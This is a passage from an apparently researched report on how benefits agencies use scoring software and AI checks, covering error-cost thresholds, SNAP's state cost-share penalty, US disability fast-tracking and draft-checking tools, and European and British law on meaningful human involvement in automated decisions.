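The threshold rule can also be used in reverse, to find the cost ratio that a threshold implies. An agency that flags every claim above a threshold *t* acts as if C_FP ÷ C_FN were *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). At a threshold of 0.10, it treats a false positive as one-ninth as bad as a false negative, and at 0.50 it treats them as equally bad. Anyone who can change the threshold therefore sets the ratio, even if they have never thought about it.

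The person who decides how to weigh the two errors can be surprisingly junior. Standard software for building classifiers often labels a case as positive when its score passes 0.50, and an analyst who leaves that setting alone makes a policy choice by accident. A vendor makes the same choice for every customer who keeps the default. Managers decide how many officers to hire and whether a flag suspends payment. Finance ministries decide what savings a fraud unit must show, and legislatures decide which errors cost an agency money.

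Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, argues that encoding a rule moves discretion from caseworkers to the people who design systems. A caseworker could soften a rule for one family, but softening an encoded rule requires redesigning the system. He compares six American state and county systems and concludes that the most important factor is who bears the loss from a mistake. In Los Angeles County's scheme to prevent homelessness, a wrong prediction means the county spends money helping someone who would have kept their home anyway. In Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, claimants bore the loss. Six cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but the comparison is useful because similar prediction software produced such different results.

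A savings target implicitly sets the ratio at which the two errors are weighed. Suppose the Treasury tells the British agency to bring in at least £3 for each £1 it spends on checks. If a check costs £100 and an incorrect claim is worth £1,600, a claim qualifies for a check when *p*, the probability that it is incorrect, is at least 300/1,600, or about 0.19. The agency will therefore flag the 4,000 claims at 0.20, although checking them costs more than it brings in once losses to claimants are counted. If the agency then starts suspending payment on every claim it flags, the threshold under the target stays at 0.19, although it should rise to 0.67. The calculation leaves out all effects on claimants whose claims are correct.

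An agency's measured return can rise when its checks harm claimants. The 7,250 checks cost £725,000 and find £3.84 million in incorrect claims, a return of £5.30 for each pound spent. If the agency also counts £1,600 in savings for each of the 500 people who missed a letter, the return rises to £6.40.

Dedyaev argues that such targets persist for a political reason, which is that officials can count the money they save and use it in the next budget, while a crisis that never happened is hard to count. Michigan's food assistance program is a small example. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that a senior official told state senators that a new AI checking tool had caught more than $150,000 of potential errors in about 1,500 case reads, or roughly $100 a case. The report gives no figure for correct payments that the tool delayed, and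 a civil liberties group has asked the state for evidence on this.

### A penalty for errors in American food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, shows how a legislature can decide how much weight each error gets. It paid out $95.8 billion to 42.4 million people in the 2025 fiscal year (October 2024 to September 2025). State offices decide the claims, but until now the federal government has covered the whole cost of the benefits, so a state that overpaid was mostly spending federal money.

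The U.S. Congress, in *H. R. 1* (2025), the budget law that President Trump signed that July, changed this. From 1 October 2027, when fiscal year 2028 begins, the share of benefits that a state must pay depends on its payment error rate:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

For 2028, states can choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates. After that, the government uses the rate from three years earlier. However, a state whose 2025 rate was about 13.3% or higher pays nothing until 2029, and a state with such a rate in 2026 pays nothing until 2030. These dates may still change, because a Senate committee has backed a one-year delay and negotiators have discussed a two-year delay, according to the Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*.

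The Department of Agriculture, which oversees the programme, put the national error rate for 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026). If nothing improves, states could owe up to $11 billion a year, according to *SNAP's New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt but Necessary Tool*, from the right-leaning think tank the American Enterprise Institute.

The rate counts overpayments and underpayments alike:

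payment error rate = sum of |benefit paid − benefit due| ÷ total benefits paid

The vertical bars mean that the sign doesn't matter, so an overpayment of $100 and an underpayment of $100 both add $100. FOX 5 New York's *USDA* reports that states together review about 50,000 case files a year and that USDA reviews roughly half of those again. For 2026, reviewers ignore monthly errors of $58 or less unless the household was ineligible (USDA, *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026*, 2025). Honest mistakes by claimants and clerks count in full, and USDA (2025) says that the rate does not measure fraud.

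The formula covers only households that receive benefits, so it leaves out those that a state wrongly refuses or cuts off. USDA measures mistakes in refusals and terminations separately, but that measure does not affect a state's share of the costs.

*Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026), an AEI working paper, shows that the incentives are more complicated than this gap suggests. Adding a household lowers a state's rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. Suppose two people are entitled to benefits in a state with a rate of 10%. A pensioner with a fixed income, a $200 benefit and an expected error of $4 (2%) would lower the rate, so the state has a reason to enrol her. A warehouse worker like Hanne, with irregular hours, a $300 benefit and an expected error of $45 (15%), would raise it.

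The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a left-leaning think tank, warned in May 2025, before the law passed, that the penalties would lead states to put up barriers, and that these could fall hardest on working families with volatile incomes. Corinth does not think the formula necessarily reduces the number of recipients, but by his calculation the same families are at risk.

A state can reduce its share of benefit costs by refusing households that are entitled to benefits. For example, a state that pays out $100 million with $10 million in errors has an error rate of 10% and owes 15% of its benefit costs. If it then refuses households entitled to $5 million because their circumstances are hard to verify, it avoids $1.5 million in errors it would have made in paying them, half overpayments and half underpayments. It now has $8.5 million in errors on $95 million in benefits, so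 its error rate falls to 8.9% and its share to 10%.

For people who are already enrolled, the formula instead favors overpayment. Corinth gives the example of a state with a single household that is due $300. If the state pays $400, the error rate is 100 ÷ 400, or 25%. If it pays $200, the rate is 100 ÷ 200, or 50%. The effect is far weaker in a real state. At an error rate of 10%, underpaying a household by $100 raises the rate as much as overpaying it by $122. The safest course is to overpay everyone by up to $58, since reviewers ignore errors that small and the extra money increases the total payments by which errors are divided. Congress has in effect given an underpayment somewhat more weight than an overpayment, and a complete refusal no weight. It seems unlikely that anyone would choose this combination deliberately, and Corinth notes that the formula is older than the penalty.

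The brackets also distort states' incentives. California paid $12.6 billion in benefits in 2025 and had an error rate of 10.93%. Getting just below 10% would save the state about $630 million a year, but further improvement would save nothing more until the rate fell below 8%. The rate is also estimated from a sample, and Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, find that states' shares will vary considerably from year to year through chance alone.

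Has the penalty led states to drop entitled people? The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, while unemployment rose slightly. Corinth divided the states by their 2024 error rates, which give them different reasons to improve in 2026:

| Error rate in 2024 | Reason to cut errors in 2026 | Average change in caseload |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Weaker | −7.0% |
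| 6% to 13.33% | Strongest | −10.3% (−9.0% without Arizona) |
| Above 13.33% | None, or a reason to keep errors high | −7.2% |

The differences were not statistically significant, and they disappeared when Corinth gave larger states more weight. This is evidence against the claim that states with more at stake cut more people. It does not rule out an effect on all states at once, as Corinth acknowledges, and the same law also tightened work requirements. Even a clear result would not have shown how many people were wrongly excluded, because a fall in the caseload includes both people who were entitled to benefits and people who were not.

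Arizona asked applicants for more documents and checked incomes more often, and its caseload fell by half. Its error rate dropped from 10.80% in 2025 to a preliminary 6.48% in 2026, which the Cato Institute presents as a success. The rate may have dropped because the state became much better at calculating benefits, or because it lost the households whose benefits are hard to calculate. The rate alone is not enough to tell which happened.

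The case for some penalty is still reasonable. States had little reason to spend their own money on accuracy before, and some are now spending it well. Indiana has paid for 65 posts in a central team that reviews extra cases before benefits go out, and reports that its error rate fell from 9.77% to 6.06%, though USDA has not yet verified the 2026 figures. But Congress also cut the federal share of administrative costs from 50% to 25%, starting in October 2026. CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* argues that this leaves states with fewer resources for this kind of work. Demanding more documents is cheaper for a state than hiring reviewers, partly because applicants do much of the work.

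### Setting the ratio openly

AEI's *How Fixing SNAP's Payment Error Rate Formula Would Change State Cost Shares* (2026), also by Corinth, proposes changing the SNAP formula to divide errors by the benefits households were due instead of the benefits they received. A $100 error on a $300 entitlement would then count as 33% in either direction. The Cato Institute wants to abolish the exception for the states with the highest rates, because it gives those states a reason to keep their rates high. Neither change would make wrongful refusals count. For that, reviewers would also have to sample refused and terminated cases, and Congress would have to count the benefits wrongly denied in those cases as errors. In the example above, the state's rate would then be 13.5 ÷ 100, or 13.5%, instead of 8.9%, and the state would no longer gain by refusing entitled people.

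For screening software, the most useful step would be to require someone to put the ratio in writing. A minister or a board, advised by claimants' organisations, could publish the weight given to each error and the reasons for it, and managers could calculate the threshold from those weights. The ratio would need a separate value for each consequence of a flag, since the same claim can justify a phone call but not a suspension. It would also need to be checked for different groups of claimants.

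Nobody knows the cost in pounds of missing a month's rent, but a range is often enough. If a false positive at the British agency costs between £300 and £900, the threshold lies between 0.17 and 0.38. The claims at 0.40 and 0.70 should be checked at either end of the range, and only the decision on those at 0.20 depends on the exact figure. Agencies may also worry that openness helps fraudsters, but they can publish the ratio without publishing which facts about a claim raise its score.

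Some people will object to putting a price on hunger or eviction at all. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) partly addresses this objection by proposing to rule out any use that breaches minimum rights before comparing the costs and benefits of the remaining uses. The paper is conceptual and does not test this approach, but the order still seems sensible for benefits. For instance, a legislature could prohibit stopping someone's only income, whatever the score, until a person has looked at the file, and apply the ratio only to less severe actions.

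## Which decisions a machine may finish and which go to a person

Even where the law requires an agency to have someone look at the file before stopping a person's only income, the agency must still decide what its software may do in other cases, such as first awards, small changes in the amount and claims that look slightly odd. Most arrangements are a version of one of five designs, or a mixture of them.

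| Design | How a claim moves | Error it reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Software recommends a result, and a person decides every claim | Both, when the person rejects bad advice | Both, when the person accepts it |
| Automatic approval | Software pays claims that look in order and sends the rest to a person, who may refuse | Wrongful exclusion by software | Wrongful payment of claims that look in order |
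| Clear cases only | Software pays or refuses when it is sure enough and passes on the rest | Both, among uncertain claims | Both, where the software is sure and wrong |
| Selection | The agency pays claims as usual, software picks some, and a person investigates those | Wrongful payment | Wrongful refusals and underpayments, unless the software looks for them |
| Draft check | A person writes the decision, and software points out possible mistakes before it goes out | Both, when the mistake is visible in the draft or the file | Both, when the evidence is missing or wrong |

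Automatic approval takes much less staff time than having officers decide every claim with advice. If an officer at Hanne's agency takes 20 minutes over a file, deciding all 100,000 claims takes about 33,000 hours, or 21 person-years. Automatic approval takes about 2,400 hours, because officers open only the 7,250 flagged files. However, the agency then pays all 600 incorrect claims that the software missed, though officers deciding every claim would have missed some of those too.

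Selecting cases for fraud investigation can use the same flags as automatic approval and cost the same, but the two differ in what happens to people the agency has already refused or underpaid. Under automatic approval, every new claim is either paid or sent to an officer. A fraud screen does not review refused claims, and each investigation it starts may cut off someone who is entitled.

### When software should pass a claim on

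The "clear cases only" design depends on what counts as clear. The standard answer is the reject option, which C. K. Chow worked out in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. "Reject" here means that the machine gives no answer and passes the item to a person, not that a claim is refused.

In the simplest version, every mistake costs 1 and passing an item on costs *d*. If the machine's best answer is right with probability *q*, answering costs 1 − *q* on average. The machine should therefore answer when

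*q* ≥ 1 − *d*

When *d* is 0.1, the machine decides a case if it estimates at least a 90% chance of being right. When *d* is 0.5 and there are two possible answers, it never needs to pass a case to a person, because the likelier answer has at most a 50% chance of being wrong.

Mistakes about benefits do not all cost the same, so the rule needs a cost for each. Let *p* again be the probability that a claim is incorrect. The British agency's costs were £1,600 for paying an incorrect claim, £100 for checking an incorrect one and £500 for checking a correct one. An automatic refusal may last until an appeal, so suppose the managers put the cost of refusing an entitled person at £10,000. The expected costs are then:

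- Pay: 1,600*p*
- Refuse: 10,000(1 − *p*)
- Pass to an officer: 100*p* + 500(1 − *p*)

Paying costs least when *p* is below 0.25, the threshold the agency had already calculated for checks. Refusing costs least only when *p* is above about 0.99. Claims in between go to officers, which in the invented caseload means the 1,000 claims at 0.70 and the 2,250 at 0.40. The software pays the 4,000 claims at 0.20 and refuses none. The agency doesn't need a separate ban on automatic refusals, because the high cost of a wrongful refusal sets the refusal threshold well above every score the software gives.

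The calculation assumes that officers are always right. If they wrongly refuse one in 20 of the entitled people whose files they check, the expected cost of checking a correct claim rises by £500, and the lower threshold moves from 0.25 to 0.40. Checking the 2,250 claims at 0.40 then gains nothing, so officers' mistakes can be a reason to pay more claims without review.

A harder problem is that software can assign a high probability to a wrong conclusion. If its programmers had not thought of back pay, a program that relied on the tax records in October would have put the probability that Hanne was overpaid at nearly 1. The rule would then have allowed the program to end her allowance without human review.

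### Fast-tracking likely awards in the United States

The US Social Security Administration screens new disability claims with a process that is similar to automatic approval but more cautious. This process, called Quick Disability Determination (QDD), scores applications with a predictive model. According to an inventory by the Social Security Administration (2024), the model is trained on application forms completed by millions of people and identifies cases where an award is highly likely and the medical evidence is easy to get.

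A flagged claim is not automatically approved. *Quick Disability Determination Cases* (Koudou and Dely, 2022) explains that the state office handling the claim assigns it within one working day to an experienced examiner, who applies the same standard of disability as in any other case. Under the Social Security Administration's regulation, *Quick Disability Determinations* (2007), the claim returns to the ordinary procedure if the examiner cannot make a fully favourable decision or cannot resolve a disagreement with the medical consultant. An examiner therefore cannot refuse a claim under the fast-track procedure. For some years the agency also let examiners decide fast-track claims without a medical consultant, but only when the decision was fully favourable. That permission was due to lapse in December 2018.

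The agency tested the process in the Boston region in 2006 and extended it to the whole country in 2008. In fiscal year 2020 the model flagged 7.1% of about 2.1 million cases. Half of the flagged cases had a decision within 13 days, compared with 100 days for the others, although about a quarter of flagged cases took more than a month. The agency sets a target for the share of cases it flags, which rose from 3.8% in 2009 to 6.5% from 2015. The threshold here too probably depends partly on a volume target.

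The best evidence that the model finds the right people is that, among adults who applied in fiscal year 2015 and received an award, 32.1% of those with a flag died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5% of those without one. Speed clearly matters for this group. The gap in waiting times is weaker evidence, because the model picks cases where evidence is easy to obtain, and examiners would probably have finished those sooner anyway. Koudou and Dely do not report how many flagged claims ended in an award or how many equally ill people the model missed.

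Fast-tracking also makes everyone else wait longer. The average wait in 2020 was 27 days for flagged cases and 113 for the others. If all cases took the same amount of work and the fast track only changed their order, everyone would have waited about 107 days without it. On that rough assumption, flagged applicants waited 80 days less and the rest waited six days more. That seems justified when so many of the flagged applicants are dying.

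The agency also tried a similar model on claims waiting for a hearing before an administrative law judge. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model estimated the chance of an award from case data, and that the agency kept the estimates from adjudicators to avoid prejudicing them. Staff generally worked first on the cases most likely to receive an award. The model greatly overestimated awards, marking 10% of cases as likely awards when the average rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5–3%. Officials still found it useful, which makes sense because wrongly marking a case only meant that somebody opened the file early, but the scores would have been too inaccurate to use for deciding claims.

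### "Automate approvals, never refusals"

The fast track follows the principle that software may approve a claim but only a person may refuse one. Many people find this attractive, and it is a good starting point, but it does not suit several kinds of claim.

Suppose the software misreads Hanne's rent and awards her 240 euros a month instead of 310. The agency records an approval, no officer opens the file, and she loses 840 euros over a year. She may never notice, since an award letter gives her less reason to complain than a refusal would. The American requirement of a *fully* favourable decision deals with much of this problem. For a housing allowance, the software could calculate what Hanne would get if everything she stated were true, and finish the decision only if it awards that amount from the date she asked for. An officer would decide the case if the award would be lower or start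 later. This test would still miss an underpayment caused by Hanne forgetting to mention a child.

Missing documents raise a similar problem. Software that closes a claim after 30 days because a payslip is missing has not formally refused it, but Hanne still gets nothing. The principle protects her only if closing a claim counts as refusing it. Software can send reminders and extend the deadline, but an officer should decide whether to close the claim, since the payslip may be in the file under the wrong label. Prediction can help here as well. Glaze and colleagues report that the American agency extended its hearing model to look for claims dismissed on procedural grounds that would otherwise have ended in an award.

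The principle works worst against organised identity fraud. A gang might file 5,000 housing claims with stolen identities, each modelled on a claim it knows was approved. Every claim looks in order, so the software pays out 1.55 million euros in the first month. Scoring claims one by one will not catch this, because the evidence is in what the claims share, such as a bank account. The agency needs a separate control that compares claims and can hold payments immediately, since no team can read 5,000 files in a day. The control will also hold payments to some genuine claimants, such as hostel residents who share an address, and for them this is a suspension by machine. It still seems right to allow these holds if they last no more than a few days and claimants can quickly prove their identity to a person, but the agency should admit that they are an exception to the principle.

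Requiring a person to make every refusal may be too strict. If a woman of 40 applies for an old-age pension, an officer who clicks "refuse" only adds delay. Asking her to confirm her date of birth before the software closes the claim would protect her at least as well. Software should be allowed to refuse a claim only when it applies a fixed rule that needs no judgement to facts the claimant has just confirmed.

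The most serious difficulty with letting only people refuse claims is that doubtful claims wait when there are too few staff to check them. With time for 500 checks a month, Hanne's agency would need more than 14 months to get through its 7,250 flagged files. Of the people waiting, 4,850 have correct claims, and they get no money in the meantime although nobody has refused them.

American disability claimants also face long waits, although a ban on automatic refusals is not the cause. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) says that the wait for an initial decision grew from 110 days in 2017 to 231 days in August 2024, when about 1.2 million initial claims were pending. Glaze and colleagues cite government auditors who found that nearly 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 before receiving a final decision on their appeals. The backlog has since shrunk by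 30%, according to the Social Security Administration's own figures in the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*.

An agency can limit the harm by paying a claim provisionally if nobody has reached the file by a fixed date. If every flagged claim at Hanne's agency were for 310 euros a month, provisional payments would send about 1.5 million euros a month to people with correct claims and up to 744,000 euros a month to people with incorrect ones. The agency would have to decide in advance whether people with incorrect claims must repay the money. The trade-off looks acceptable for this caseload, but it would be much worse for a benefit where most applicants turn out not to qualify. In that case, more officers may be the only real remedy.

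### Software that checks a judge's draft

In a draft check, software checks the text of a decision, but people decide whether to pay the claimant. Staff at the Social Security Administration use a tool called Insight to check disability appeal decisions. A judge gives instructions, a decision writer drafts the text, and the judge reviews it. The decisions follow a fixed sequence of five questions, from whether the claimant is working to whether they could do any other work. This structure makes the text much easier for software to read.

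The writer runs the draft through Insight, which extracts the findings and reasons from the text, adds facts from the agency's records, and applies fixed rules and statistical models to look for about 30 quality issues. For example, it can compare the claimant's date of birth with an age-related regulation cited in the draft and alert the writer if the regulation does not apply. According to Glaze and colleagues, the program does not recommend a remedy, and it displays a reminder to staff to treat each alert as a starting point for their own analysis. Staff at the appeals level also use Insight to examine decisions that judges have already issued.

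The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) gives the fullest account of how people used Insight. A voluntary pilot at the appeals level began in January 2017 with 46 analysts and 660 decisions. The agency then offered Insight to everyone at that level and studied about 50,000 cases over five months. Analysts used it 55–60% of the time, and the officials who decide the appeals used it about 25% of the time.

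| | With Insight | Without Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases that came back to the analyst because of quality problems | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Cases also took 4.7 days less on average with Insight. These differences are encouraging, but nobody knows how much of them Insight caused, because the agency did not assign cases at random. Analysts chose whether to use the program, and the better analysts may have been keener on it. A second study of two kinds of alert found that more than 86% were right. The fraud flags in the invented caseload had a precision of only 33%, but finding a contradiction in a text is easier than predicting whether a claim is wrong.

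The inspector general's office also surveyed staff. Of 274 respondents who had used Insight, 74% found it useful and 20% said its alerts were inaccurate. At the appeals level, 75 people said it made them faster and 15 said it made them slower, but in the hearing offices 7 said it made them faster and 16 slower. One user explained that most of the feedback arrived after the draft was complete, so acting on it meant rewriting.

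By September 2018 all hearing offices had Insight, and decision writers had to use it, but only for fully favourable decisions. This was a strange place to start if the aim was to protect claimants, because checking awards can prevent wrongful payments and spare people a later reversal but does not help someone whom a judge is about to refuse. The agency planned to extend the requirement to refusals later.

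The agency had hoped that Insight would reduce the number of cases the appeals level sends back to judges. The auditors could not tell whether it had, because the hearing offices did not compare decisions written with and without it. The agency's disability policy office also had not reviewed Insight's alerts to see whether they matched its policy. The agency, which had spent more than $3.4 million on Insight by then, agreed to fix both problems. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy as limited.

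Even a perfect version of Insight would miss many errors, because a refusal can be consistent and cite the right regulations but still be wrong about, for example, how long the claimant can stand.

The National Academy of Social Insurance described both Insight and the fast track as in use in April 2025. More recent evidence is weaker. A federal data catalogue still lists the Social Security Administration's *Predictive Model For Quick Decision (PMD)*, with a change dated May 2026, which suggests that the agency maintains the data for the fast track. In July 2026, the agency said in *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* that initial decisions were arriving 40 days faster than in January 2025. That figure covers all initial claims, so it doesn't measure what either program contributed.

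### Checking food assistance before it is paid

American states have begun to use AI for a similar check on SNAP, where the new federal penalty gives them a reason to find errors before they pay benefits. In Michigan, the state's tool had completed 17,500 pre-payment checks in three months, far more than a team of people could do in a year, according to March testimony reported by Michigan Public.

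The risk to claimants depends on what follows an alert. If the file goes back to a caseworker with a note about a possible mistake, the alert serves as a check on a draft and can catch underpayments as well as overpayments. If payment stops until somebody deals with the alert, it is closer to a suspension. The civil liberties group that has asked for the state's records is particularly worried about complicated applications and those from people whose first language is not English. Its concern has some basis, because another Michigan agency's software wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud.

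No independent test of Michigan's tool has come out, but a simulation gives an idea of what such tools might achieve. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, compared three ways for experienced staff to review cases before payment:

- In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error. Reviewers start at the top and search chosen parts of each file, such as earned income. Each search takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting whatever errors are there.
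- In AI-based review, a language model compares the documents with what the caseworker entered and flags specific discrepancies. A reviewer spends 5 minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the real errors.
- In combined review, staff check all the flags first, in order of risk, and then search the cases without flags.

Chohlas-Wood generated the flags artificially, without a language model, using federal quality-control records in which auditors had already found the errors in a random sample of households. Errors that would show in the file, such as a mistyped wage, had an 80% chance of being flagged, while those that would not, such as an undeclared job, were never flagged. The simulation then added enough false flags that 80% of all flags marked real errors. The risk model was trained on records from 2022 and 2023, and the test used records from 2024.

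In 27 jurisdictions (states plus the District of Columbia), the simulated error rate started at 6% or more, the level at which the penalty begins. Combined review brought 26 of them below 6%, risk-based review 25 and AI-based review 19. Where both risk-based and combined review succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much as combined review. AI-based review alone was enough in California, but in Massachusetts the rate was still too high after it had caught every error that a program could detect from the file.

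Much of the sevenfold difference comes directly from the assumptions. A reviewer checking flags gets through 12 an hour and, at 80% real and 80% corrected, fixes about 7.7 errors. A reviewer searching files gets through 6 parts an hour and fixes at most 3, even if every one of them contains an error. Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time:

| Changed assumption | Cost of risk-based review compared with combined review (median) |
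|---|---|
| None | about 7 times |
| A search succeeds 80% of the time | 2.8 times |
| A search takes 5 minutes | 3.5 times |
| A search takes 20 minutes | 14.0 times |
| A flag takes 10 minutes to check | 4.2 times |
| The risk model knows exactly which cases contain errors | 3.0 times |

Combined review stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions in every test, which is fairly strong evidence that it saves money there, though not of how much. The search time deserves more doubt. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced caseworkers checked both earned and unearned income in under 5 minutes, or about 2.5 minutes for each part. Costs in the table are proportional to search time, so at 2.5 minutes the ratio would probably drop below 2. Such quick searches might also miss more errors, which would raise the ratio again.

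The tests also leave out the assumption that matters most to claimants, that 80% of flags are real. Chohlas-Wood varied the share of visible errors the software finds (60% or 100%) but not this figure. If only 40% of flags were real, reviewers would have twice as many to check for the same number of errors. That would add about as much time as doubling the minutes per flag, so combined review would probably still be cheaper. Claimants would fare worse, because false flags would grow sixfold, from one to six for every four real ones. Each false flag could mean a delayed payment or another request for documents, and the simulation counts neither.

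Like the official error rate, it leaves out wrongful refusals. Chohlas-Wood recommends comparing flags with independent human assessments, then running pilots that also measure processing times and paperwork. Michigan could start by publishing how many of its alerts a caseworker confirmed, how many concerned underpayments, and how long the other households waited for their money.

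## When human involvement counts in law

A Michigan caseworker who reads an alert and then settles the case is, at least on paper, the decision-maker. European data protection law restricts some decisions made without real human involvement, which gives agencies in Europe a reason to claim that a person decided. Lawyers therefore have to determine whether a caseworker actually made the decision or only clicked to approve it.

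### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The leading interpretation is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. The court held that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are all met:

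1. There is a decision.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.
3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The third condition is seldom in doubt when an agency grants, cuts or ends a benefit, so most of the argument is about the first two.

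If all three conditions are met, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, whether or not the claimant invokes Article 22. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person explicitly consents to, or that EU or national law authorises. The first two are of little use to a benefits agency, because it has no contract with Hanne, and someone who needs help with her rent is hardly free to refuse consent. The agency therefore has to rely on legislation. According to the CJEU, a law that authorises automated decisions must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the result. It must also require sound statistical methods and steps to minimise errors.

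An agency without such a law can avoid the prohibition by involving a person in each decision. This is quicker than asking parliament for a statute, so what that person does matters a great deal.

### When the score is already the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a woman identified as OQ was denied a loan after the agency passed on negative information about her. She asked what data it held. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

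The court rejected that defence. The German judges who referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law would leave a gap in people's protection. The credit agency would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the score was calculated.

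Whether the same applies to a fraud score depends on how closely officers follow it. At Hanne's agency, the software flags 7,250 claims, of which 2,400 are incorrect. If officers investigate and act only on those 2,400, the score does not determine who loses money. If they end 7,000 of the 7,250 awards, they agree with the software 97% of the time, and the agency looks much like the banks. At least 4,600 of those 7,000 people would have had correct claims. But a high agreement rate doesn't prove that officers are accepting flags without checking them, since they should nearly always agree with very accurate software. To find out, an agency would have to compare the agreement rate with the software's precision, measured independently.

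It is also unclear whether SCHUFA covers internal scores, because the case involved two organisations, whereas a benefits agency often scores its own claimants. An agency that does so holds both the score and the reasons for it, which weakens the argument about a gap in legal protection. But the court's broad reading of "decision" does not depend on how many organisations take part. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, the city's data protection commissioner drew a parallel with AI systems that do preparatory work for decisions. The judgment does not settle the question, but extending it to internal scores seems the better view where officers almost always follow them.

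### Britain's version since February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling.

The new rules, in force since 5 February 2026, also change how the law treats automated decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An agency may now automate a significant decision without special statutory authority, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. In that case the agency needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together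 with a contract or law that requires or authorises the decision. Software could therefore decide a housing allowance based on rent and wages, but automating a decision on Personal Independence Payment, which depends on health, would have to meet one of these conditions.

The agency must still tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. While the bill was in Parliament, Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that it removed the right not to have significant decisions made by computers alone, except where sensitive data are involved. The objection is accurate, since for other decisions the claimant now has a right to human intervention only after the decision is made.

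The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, separates human *involvement*, which happens before a decision takes effect, from human *intervention*, which a claimant requests later. Intervention can be a poor substitute for involvement when rent is due. According to the ICO's guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), an agency has up to a month to act on a request and can take two more if the case is complex. A claimant who pays rent monthly could miss three payments before the deadline passed.

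Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, stating that a particular kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. They could in principle declare a weak form of review sufficient. The Act already has a weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a process falls outside the rules if a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A process would probably pass that test even if the person had a "reject" button and never used it. Parliament chose different wording for everyone else, so "meaningful" involvement presumably requires more than the opportunity to intervene.

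### Authority, competence, information and time

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the most detailed list of what a reviewer needs:

- authority and discretion to alter the decision
- enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- the relevant data and factors behind the decision, which the reviewer must take into account
- a place in the process early enough to affect the outcome

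Neither designing the system nor typing in the data counts as involvement. The EU's data protection authorities adopted a similar but shorter test in their 2018 guidelines, under which someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider all the relevant data. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's councils, adds that review should be timely.

In the regulator's list, "timely" refers to when the review happens, and the list sets no minimum duration. A minimum is still implied, because a reviewer cannot take the relevant data into account without time to read them.

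The ICO also says that occasional spot checks are not enough, since the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Suppose Hanne's agency has officers review a random 1,000 of its 92,750 unflagged claims before approval and approves the rest automatically. The other 91,750 decisions are still solely automated. It makes no difference that they are approvals, because the general British rules cover any legal effect, and the ICO expressly mentions approving a benefit. The rules for police data, by contrast, cover only *adverse* legal effects. A British agency that automates only its approvals must therefore still provide the safeguards to everyone it approves this way if its software profiles claimants. Someone awarded too little may need those safeguards.

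The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as a draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported in August that the guidance was still not final, and the firm expects that courts will have to take the eventual code into account.

Calling a tool "decision support" is poor evidence that a human makes the decision. When the UK Information Commissioner's Office looked at recruitment, many employers used this label for their tools, but the regulator found that there was often no meaningful human involvement (Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*). Benefits agencies have much the same incentive to use the label.

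### The EU AI Act

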